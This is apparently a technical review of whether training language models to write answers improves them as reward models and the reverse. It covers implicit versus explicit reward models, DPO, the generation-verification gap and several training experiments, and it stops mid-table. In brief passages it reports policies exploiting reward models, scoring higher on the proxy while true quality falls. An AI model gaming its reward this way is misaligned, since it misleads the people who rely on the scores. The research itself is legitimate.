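# Skill transfer between generators and reward models, and the conversion of written feedback into reward-model data

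## Generators, reward models and the data each is trained on

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers use these networks as generators, which write answers to people's requests, and as reward models, which read a request and a finished answer and return a judgment of the answer, usually a single number. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so to train a generator, developers collect human judgments of answers, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the generator until its answers score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

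Developers usually build the generator and the reward model from the same pretrained network, which raises the question of whether learning to write better answers also makes a model a better judge of them, and whether practice at judging improves its writing. A person who reads an answer can comment freely on what went wrong, where, and how to fix it, but reward models mostly train on rows with a few fixed fields, such as "answer A is better than answer B". A second question is therefore what information is lost when a person or program converts the comment into a row, and how much the conversion costs.

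### One network, two output layers

Pretraining adjusts a network until it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) well across a large body of text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into two parts. The backbone reads a sequence of tokens and turns it into a list of numbers, the hidden representation. The unembedding matrix turns that list into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities. The generator writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it to the text and running again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

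A standard reward model keeps the backbone but replaces the last layer, the unembedding matrix, with a linear head. The head multiplies each number in the hidden representation by its own weight and adds up the products to get the score. In the usual arrangement, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the head reads the representation at the last token, after the backbone has processed the whole prompt and answer.

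The linear head that replaces the unembedding matrix in a reward model is tiny compared with the rest of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with hidden representations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its unembedding matrix would have roughly half a billion weights, while a linear head on the same backbone would have 4,096. Most of what the network has learned about subjects such as chemistry or French grammar is in the backbone, which is the main reason to expect some skill transfer between writing and judging.

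A generator and a reward model often start as the same model and are then trained for different tasks. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers took a generator that they had already fine-tuned on human-written answers, removed its unembedding layer and trained it to output a score. They used only a 6-billion-parameter reward model, although their largest generator had 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the smaller model saved a great deal of computation and that training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

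A network with a linear head is an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no head at all. It is simply a generator, and its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the generator gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a reference model gives it (normally the same generator before this round of training), and β is a fixed positive constant. If training has doubled the probability of an answer and β is 0.1, the score is about 0.07. If training has halved the probability, the score is about −0.07. Raising an answer's score therefore always means making the generator more likely to write it, which is not true of a model with a separate head.

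A generative reward model gives its judgment as text. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. More elaborate versions write a critique and then a verdict. Lambert reprints an influential instruction for these versions, under which the model briefly explains how two answers compare and then outputs a symbol for the winner or for a tie.

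Surveys classify these models differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) uses the same three classes but labels the explicit kind "discriminative", while *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies that label to both explicit and implicit models because they return only a number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes linear heads for making little use of the network's ability to write. A generative reward model judges by writing, so it is a natural place to check whether skills transfer between generators and reward models.

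### The Bradley-Terry loss

Human judgments of answers most often arrive as comparisons, and a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that every answer has an underlying strength r, and that a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, this amounts to minimizing

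loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigned a 69% probability to the labeler's choice. The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler had preferred the other answer, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training on the actual choice pushes the scores further apart, and at a difference of 2.0 the loss falls to 0.13.

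The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, so a single score does not show whether an answer is good. The data have the same limitation because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the one it was paired with, and both may be wrong.

Razin and colleagues compare explicit and implicit reward models by training both on the same pairs with this loss, so that only the formula for r differs. They measure accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%.

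### The fixed formats

Preference pairs are the most common data format, but there are others. The table below gives an invented example of each. In every row except the step-label row, the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", answer A is "About six minutes" and answer B is "Twelve minutes, then cool it under the tap".

| Format | Example row |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | chosen: A; rejected: B |
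| Rating | A: 5 out of 7 |
| Per-attribute rating | B: correctness 1, clarity 5, completeness 4 |
| Thumbs up or down | B: down |
| Step label | Problem: 3 × (4 + 2). Step "4 + 2 = 6": +1. Step "3 × 6 = 16": −1 |
| Rubric | Gives a time between five and seven minutes (weight 5); covers when to start timing (weight 3); keeps to two sentences (weight 1) |

A single project often collects several of these kinds of data. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers, rated them overall from 1 to 7, and marked yes or no for faults such as made-up facts or harmful advice. Reward models that score each step in a chain of reasoning are trained on step labels, typically −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one.

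A rubric is different because it belongs to the prompt, and a judge still has to apply it to each answer. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model looked at a prompt with seven ranked answers and wrote three to five criteria, each with a whole-number weight from 1 to 5. This rubric then stayed fixed throughout training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also kept each rubric fixed and used another language model to judge answers criterion by criterion. One simple way to get a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets, which would give Answer A in the table 6 points out of 9.

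Fixed formats became standard for practical reasons, including speed. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, reports that ranking also tends to be easier for people than scoring, because reducing a complicated text to one number is hard and poorly defined.

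Developers can also pool such rows across workers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as the product of pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers. Pooling these preferences makes sense only if one worker's "A over B" can stand in for another's. It roughly can, since InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their disagreements went into the same dataset, though, and the Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single set of strengths, even when two people want different things.

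The last reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss can be computed directly from a preference pair but has no input for a paragraph of comments.

Numeric scores leave out information that written comments can contain. *Bridging the Gap* illustrates this with a summary of a text about the promise and the ethical problems of artificial intelligence. The summary reads "AI can change industries." Its per-attribute scores are 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, while a written comment reads "Misses the ethical concerns." A writer can tell from the comment what to add, but can tell from the 0.7 only that something is off.

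Converting one fixed format to another also loses information. Labelers often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers then usually reduce the rating to chosen and rejected. Meta kept the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, by subtracting a margin inside the loss, but removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. So a format can discard real information without much harm to the reward model, though experiments are needed to show how far this holds for written comments.

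### How a reward model trains a generator

During reinforcement learning, the generator is called the policy. It writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. If this process goes too far, the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The main part of InstructGPT's training objective was to maximize r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ), averaged over the policy's own answers. The penalty has the same form as the implicit reward above because the implicit reward is derived by solving this maximization problem.

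Many of the later experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0 give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less. GRPO does not need the additional network, typically about as large as the policy, that the older algorithm PPO uses to estimate the expected score. GRPO also suits reward models trained on comparisons, because adding a constant to every score in the group does not change the advantages.

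DeepSeek still used GRPO to train its V4 models, but with a different kind of reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for tasks without an automatic check, the company replaced reward models that output only a score with the policy network itself, which acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the network's judging and writing together. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with robust scoring and a much smaller need for human annotation. Lambert, however, reports that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones on tests of reward models. DeepSeek's account makes it plausible that one set of weights can hold both skills at very large scale, but it is the developer's own account, and joint training alone cannot show whether learning to judge improved the model's writing or each skill improved separately.

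### The generation-verification gap

Much of the case for reward models rests on the intuition that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data works. For tasks where answers are right or wrong, researchers study this as the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

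*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has a simple version. The model writes several answers to each question, and a selection rule, for instance a majority vote, picks one. If the pick is correct more often than a single attempt would be, the gap is positive. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more general definition. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers from a generator f. Now let a judge g score those answers, and reweight them by the scores, for example by throwing out everything below a threshold. Then

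gap(f, g) = J(f after reweighting by g) − J(f).

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and the judge keeps 50, of which 30 are correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides this gain by the largest gain possible. Here it is 20 points divided by 60, or one third. The relative gap matters for strong models because if a generator is already right 99% of the time, its absolute gap cannot exceed one point, however good the judge.

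On this definition, the gap depends on the generator's variety as well as the judge's skill. If a generator always writes the same answer to a question, the gap is zero even with a perfect judge. The gap also may not be positive. Song and colleagues found no positive gap in their smallest models with nearly every judging method they tried. In experiments with made-up facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure to the data, and cites other work on tasks where models seem to generate better than they verify.

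The gap is the difference between how well a model judges and how well it writes at one moment, whereas transfer is the change in one skill when the model trains on the other. A model could judge far better than it writes and still not become a better judge by training on writing, and a model with no gap could improve at both skills by training on either.

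## Mathematical results on whether judging requires the ability to generate

An implicit reward model uses the same probabilities to write answers and to judge them, so if learning to judge required learning to write, the effect should be strongest in these models. The model scores an answer y to a prompt x as β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and a reference model assign to the answer, and β is a scaling constant. Some researchers have claimed, based on this formula, that every generator is already a reward model. A later theorem shows that an implicit reward model can rank answers perfectly and still have almost no chance of writing a correct one.

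### Where the implicit reward comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the usual RLHF objective. Under this objective, the policy π maximizes its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers.

If π may be any probability distribution at all, this problem has an exact solution:

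π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability for that answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing these products by Z(x), their sum over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, the rewards are 0.1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 0.1. The factors are e (about 2.72) for A and 1 for B, so the products are 0.54 and 0.80, and Z is 1.34. The best policy writes A about 40% of the time and B about 60%.

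Researchers knew this solution before 2023, but it was hard to use because nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β × ln Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, as any constant added to both scores would. In the example, the first term is 0.07 for A and −0.03 for B. Both are about 0.03 below the true rewards, but their difference is still 0.1.

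Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

loss = −ln σ( β × ln( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β × ln( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

Training a generator by minimizing this loss is called direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down, with a stronger push for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters and reported that it did at least as well as reinforcement learning with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue. A generator trained with DPO is the same model as an implicit reward model trained on preference pairs, so it can both write answers and score them.

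### The claim that every generator is a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of the form β × ln(π/π_ref) for some generator π. A developer who uses only rewards of this form, called implicit rewards, can therefore still represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express.

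Conversely, the formula gives, for any generator and any reference model, a reward function for which that generator is the best policy. Every generator is therefore a reward model, but only in a weak sense, because the reward need not be sensible. Before training, π equals π_ref, so the ratio is 1 and every answer scores zero. Training then raises the scores of answers it makes more likely and lowers the scores of those it makes less likely.

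The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the answer's score is a sum with one term per token. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses this sum in place of a trained reward model to estimate preferences between answers without collecting more labels.

Others have made stronger claims about models that have had no preference training. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), reports a finding that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. *LC-ERD* (2026) offers a proof along these lines. It equates the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities with the value estimates of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward under which observed behavior would be optimal. In pretraining, the observed behavior is the training text, so the recovered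 reward measures how well an answer agrees with that text, rather than the answer's quality. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a developer wants the model to know about but not to assert in half of its answers. A reward recovered from text written by that population could rate the misconception about as highly as the truth.

Even a good implicit reward can disagree with what the same model prefers to write. In the two-answer example, the best policy scores A above B, as the true reward does, but writes B more often because the reference model favored B so heavily. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when this happens. The best policy still prefers to write the worse answer, or is at best indifferent, whenever

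ln( π_ref(worse) / π_ref(better) ) ≥ ( r(better) − r(worse) ) / β.

Here the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, and the right side is 1. Yang and colleagues present this as a flaw in DPO, since training can reduce the loss while the generator still gives the rejected answers higher probability. They also acknowledge that the exact optimum of RLHF has the same property, so the cause seems to be the penalty for diverging from the reference model more than anything specific to DPO. In either case, the implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer is than under the reference model, and an answer can become much more likely and still be improbable.

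### A theorem that separates judging from generating

Several groups have found that implicit reward models rank unseen answers less accurately than explicit ones. On *RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark, an explicit reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.0, while the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model from the same family averaged 55.4. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

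Razin and colleagues disprove one explanation in the literature for why implicit reward models fall behind other reward models. According to this explanation, an implicit model has to learn both to find correct answers and to check them, because training raises the score of a correct answer by making the model more likely to write it. If finding a correct answer is much harder than checking one, such a model should fall behind a reward model that only has to check.

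Their theorem concerns tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if, for every valid prompt, it scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. A verifier never ranks such a pair wrongly. The theorem establishes that an implicit reward model can be a verifier with margin δ even though, for every prompt,

π(correct|x) ≤ π_ref(correct|x) × exp(δ/β),

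where π(correct|x) is the total probability that the generator writes some correct answer.

The proof builds such a generator from the reference model by multiplying the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaving the incorrect answers unchanged, and dividing everything by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimal policy from the DPO derivation when the reward is δ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Every correct answer has an implicit score of δ − β × ln Z(x), and every incorrect one has −β × ln Z(x), so the difference is exactly δ. Z(x) is greater than 1 because, before the division, some probabilities went up and none went down. Dividing by Z(x) therefore lowers the increased probabilities of the correct answers, which gives the upper bound.

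Suppose δ and β are both 0.1 and the reference model writes a correct answer with probability 10⁻¹², or once in a trillion attempts. The factor exp(δ/β) is then e, so the new probability is at most about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². The resulting model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but it would need at least about 370 billion attempts, on average, to write a correct answer.

Razin and colleagues also state the result in terms of how a generator's chance of a correct answer changes as prompts get longer. They call a generator efficient if this chance shrinks at most polynomially with prompt length, so that a polynomial number of attempts is enough to get a correct answer. If the reference model is not efficient, multiplying its chances by a constant cannot make it efficient. An implicit reward model built from it can therefore be a perfect verifier without being an efficient generator.

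The constant is small only if the margin is small compared with β. Every verifier in this strict sense must multiply the odds of writing a correct answer by at least exp(δ/β), because each correct answer's probability must rise by at least that factor relative to each incorrect one's. With a margin δ of 0.3 and β of 0.01, the factor is about 10¹³, so a generator that began by answering correctly one time in a trillion would end up correct about nine times in ten. A model that separated all right answers from all wrong ones by such a wide margin would therefore also have to be good at writing correct answers. But accuracy on preference pairs depends only on which answer scores higher, so any positive margin is enough.

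The theorem proves that a model can judge answers without being able to write them, but not that training would produce such a model. The construction starts from complete knowledge of which answers are correct, and the proof does not establish whether gradient descent would arrive at anything similar from a limited set of examples. A model trained to judge might well learn to write along the way.

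### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues used a problem from graph theory to test whether training can produce a model that can judge solutions but not generate them. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits each vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route through ten vertices takes ten lookups, but no known method finds such routes quickly in all large graphs.

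The researchers generated random graphs with ten vertices, each with at least one cycle. Each training pair had a chosen answer that listed the vertices in an order that formed a cycle and a rejected answer whose order did not. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 of these pairs, starting from Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and tested them on 200 new pairs.

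Both kinds of model ranked every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, accuracy averaged over three runs was 0.993 for the implicit models and 0.980 for the explicit models. The implicit models then generated one answer for each graph in the training and test sets, and none was a Hamiltonian cycle. Results were similar with different numbers of vertices, edge densities, learning rates and values of β.

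This is good evidence against the double-burden explanation, since the implicit models judged slightly better than the explicit ones on a task they could not perform. It is weaker evidence that their writing did not improve at all. Ten vertices allow 181,440 closed routes, so a model that listed the vertices in random order would produce any particular cycle about once in that many attempts. Each trained model made only 1,200 attempts, so even if training had made it a hundred times better than guessing, it could easily have produced no correct answer.

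The strict definition of a verifier also covers every wrong answer, but the test set has only one per graph. A model could pass this test and still overrate wrong routes it was not tested on.

### Why implicit reward models depend on wording

Implicit reward models often judge worse than explicit ones, and if the need to write answers is not the cause, something else must be. Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in how training on one pair changes the scores of other answers. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed a frozen backbone, so that training changes only the linear head of an explicit model or the unembedding matrix of an implicit one.

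To illustrate the problem, suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers, and the training pair marks "yes" as chosen and "no" as rejected. Training changes only the rows of the unembedding matrix for those two tokens. Suppose this adds 1 to the logit for "yes" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "no".

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit score (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
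| yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.055 |
| certainly | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.045 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.145 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.045 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes" here, but its score has fallen because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability of "yes" has risen. The score of "nope" has fallen by the same proportion. The model now ranks "yes" above "no" but has learned nothing about "certainly" and "nope", which are still tied.

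Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for training answers that are one token long. The implicit model's accuracy on answers that did not appear in training stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts and however well the backbone represents meaning. An explicit model can do better because its score depends on the hidden representation of the prompt and answer together. If the backbone represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. The theorem guarantees that, after enough training, the explicit model ranks a new pair correctly whenever the direction that best separates the training data would.

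For longer answers, the researchers calculated the effect of a single small training step. In an explicit model, the score of a new answer changes in proportion to

h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) ),

where h is the hidden representation and the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The new answer's score goes up if its representation lines up better with the chosen answer than with the rejected one, whatever words it uses.

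The formula for an implicit model compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers and gives each comparison a coefficient between −2 and 2. When a token matches one in the chosen answer, the coefficient is positive, and similar contexts raise the new answer's score. When the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, and it is likely to be when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer and raise the score of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

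An experiment with simple agree-or-disagree prompts, in which the backbone was also trained, supported this. The chosen answers were sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were sentences such as "My judgement: never". Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then swapped in new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" against "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, which is so far below 50% that they must have systematically reversed the preference. The experiment used only a few hand-written sentences, chosen to share little wording, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use.

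### Tests on chat and math data

For a more realistic comparison, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences between chat answers. They used six open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and three random seeds per model, which gave 18 matched comparisons per test set. GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrased and translated versions of the test answers. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning.

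In the table, accuracy is the average over all 18 runs. The last column counts the comparisons that the explicit model won, those that ended within one percentage point, and those that the implicit model won.

| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins / ties / implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
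| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 / 3 / 2 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 / 2 / 0 |
| RewardBench, math | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 / 0 / 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 / 4 / 7 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 / 5 / 13 |

The explicit models did better on chat answers in every form. On math and code, which the training data did not target, the implicit models matched or beat them.

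Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording, but the chat results support this less directly than the win counts suggest. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds of model by between six and seven points, while translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores by about 11 points and the implicit models' by only 3. The explicit models stayed ahead mainly because they already led by more than 10 points on the original test answers. The researchers attribute this initial lead to wording too, since the new chat answers in the original test resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but the chat results alone cannot separate sensitivity to wording from generally weaker learning.

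After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, explicit and implicit reward models both reached about 97% accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. On the math part of RewardBench, which has similar problems in a different style, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Both kinds had learned the training task about equally well, so weaker learning cannot explain the gap.

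The theory does not explain why implicit models do better on some unfamiliar subjects, and Razin and colleagues expect that factors besides wording are involved. On the math part of RewardBench, implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7%, while those trained on math scored 51.5%.

They tested two other possible causes. An explicit model's score normally comes from the representation of the finished answer, while an implicit model also uses the representations at every earlier token. The implicit score also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pattern stayed much the same when they averaged over all token positions in the explicit model or removed the reference model from the implicit one.

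The researchers also tested the simplest generative reward model, whose score is the probability of the token "Yes". It behaved much like an explicit model, with 71.4% on the original chat answers and an average of 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated ones. This model has no linear head and uses the same unembedding matrix as a generator, but its score does not depend on how likely it would be to write the answer. So the weakness of implicit models seems to come from scoring an answer by its own token probabilities, not from using a generator as a judge.

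Judging answers better is also different from training better generators. Razin and colleagues' results rule out a gap between generating and verifying as the reason implicit reward models rank answers less accurately, but they allow that such a gap may help explain why DPO often produces weaker generators than RLHF.

### What the theory permits

An implicit reward model uses the same weights to judge and write answers, but skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. Such a model can, mathematically, rank answers perfectly and still have a negligible chance of writing a correct one. Conversely, a generator that was nearly always right would give every answer a score of zero if it were its own reference model, and so would tie every pair.

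When the backbone is free to change, practice at judging alters the representations the model uses for writing, but none of these theorems determines whether the writing gets better or worse. Measuring the effect requires training models, for instance by teaching them to check their own answers and then testing what they write.

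## Training experiments on transfer between generating and judging

A clean test of transfer would train a model on only one skill and measure both skills before and after. Most experiments on whether writing helps judging instead train a model to judge and add writing practice. They can show that writing practice helps a model that is also learning to judge, but not that training a model only to write would make it a better judge. A 2026 experiment on transfer in the other direction came much closer to a clean test by training models only to judge and then testing their writing.

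### Early evidence from math verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and trained models from the GPT-3 family to pick out correct solutions. They first fine-tuned a generator for two passes through the training problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and each counted as correct if it reached the right final answer. A separate network, the verifier, learned to predict after every token whether the solution would turn out correct. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and the verifier chose one. This raised the share of problems solved by about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

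Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on the same next-token objective as the generator, alongside the correctness labels. They compared it with a verifier trained on the labels alone and called the added objective "a strict improvement". This made sense to them, since a better understanding of the language of solutions should help a model tell them apart. They published the comparison only as a plot, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

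A gain like this may be transfer, meaning that practice at writing solutions teaches the judge something new about what correct solutions look like. Or the practice may only protect what the network already knew. A newly added output head starts with random weights, and the large early gradients it sends back through the network can damage the representations learned in pretraining. A loss that preserves the network's ability to write would limit that damage without teaching it anything new.

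### Keeping a reward model able to write

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from the idea of protection. Their method, GRM, adds a reward head to a generator but keeps the original output layer next to it. Both read the same hidden representation, and training minimizes

loss = (1 − α) × L_reward + α × L_text,

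where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs, L_text is a loss on the output layer's writing, and α sets the balance. The researchers tried three forms of L_text. Two were versions of the DPO loss. The simplest only raised the probability of the chosen answer, and it gave the most stable results.

With Gemma 2B as the base model and 40,000 training pairs, the simplest version raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on new pairs from the same dataset. Accuracy rose more, from 70.3% to 78.7%, on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data. The gain was often larger when there was less training data. With Mistral 7B, the average score on RewardBench, a standard collection of tests for reward models, rose by about 10 points after training on 40,000 pairs and by about 3 after training on 400,000.

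Yang and colleagues also tried freezing the backbone and training only the new head, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged. This did worst of all the methods on the same tests, with 63.9% on the familiar data and 68.6% on HHH-Alignment. The backbone has to change for the model to judge well, and the text loss seems to help by restricting how it changes.

GRM's reward models were also harder to exploit. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 answers, then scored the picks with a "gold" reward model trained on the full dataset. With 7B reward models, GRM's picks reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model's. When the researchers trained a generator with PPO against the ordinary models, its gold scores soon began to fall while the scores it was training on kept rising. These tests measure agreement with a reward model trained on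 more data, and only indirectly measure agreement with people.

### One output layer for both tasks

GRM's writing and judging share a backbone but have separate output layers. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, went further and trained one network to do both tasks as text. As a judge, it is a generative reward model that answers "Yes" or "No" about a solution, in some versions after writing out a step-by-step check. The joint loss is

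loss = L_verify + λ × L_correct,

where L_verify is the next-token loss on these judgments and L_correct is the same kind of loss on correct solutions. Setting λ to 0 removes the practice at writing solutions.

The researchers trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and on two string tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of a list of words. On all three tasks, verifiers trained with the joint loss chose correct solutions more often than verifiers trained with λ = 0, whether or not they wrote out a check of the solution first. Intermediate values of λ worked best, around one quarter for GSM8K, and too much solution data made the verifiers worse. These ablations are also published as plots without exact figures.

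Zhang and colleagues also tested whether learning to judge improves generation. They added written checks to the training data of a generator trained to imitate correct solutions. It then solved more problems in at least one of several attempts, with a larger gain on the string tasks than on GSM8K. The researchers suggest the difference arose because a program wrote the checks for the string tasks, so they were always right, while a language model wrote those for GSM8K and could make mistakes.

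The content of the checks may matter as much as their accuracy. In the last-letter task, a check of the answer "b n" for the names Jacob and Vivian tests whether b is the last letter of Jacob and then whether n is the last letter of Vivian. A model that learns to write such checks has practically learned to solve the task. The GSM8K checks came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is more capable than the Gemma models being trained, so they also added outside knowledge about the problems. The experiment shows that training on data about judging can improve a generator, but the generator might also have improved if given the same information in another form.

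### Learning to write good and bad answers alike

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write answers and then to judge them, in two separate stages. In the first stage, the model reads a prompt and learns to write two different answers, one after the other, with no label showing which is better. In the second, it reads the prompt with both answers and learns to output "A" or "B" for the better one.

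The second stage uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the preferred answer slightly below 1. If d is the model's raw score (logit) for "A" minus its raw score for "B", and A is the preferred answer, the loss becomes

loss = −ln σ(d) + ε × d.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for large score differences. With the researchers' ε of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 2.2, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 90%, so training no longer pushes the two scores apart indefinitely.

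The closest comparison for GRAM is a generative reward model that uses label smoothing but skips GRAM's first stage. Wang and colleagues also retested the GRM loss on their own base models. The table shows percent accuracy with and without training on text generation. All GRM rows use the simplest text loss.

| Writing practice | Base model and preference pairs | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
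| Imitating chosen answers (GRM) | Gemma 2B, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| Imitating chosen answers (GRM) | Mistral 7B, 40,000 | RewardBench | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| Imitating chosen answers (GRM) | Mistral 7B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GRM loss, retested | Llama 3.1 8B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 74.1 | 77.4 |
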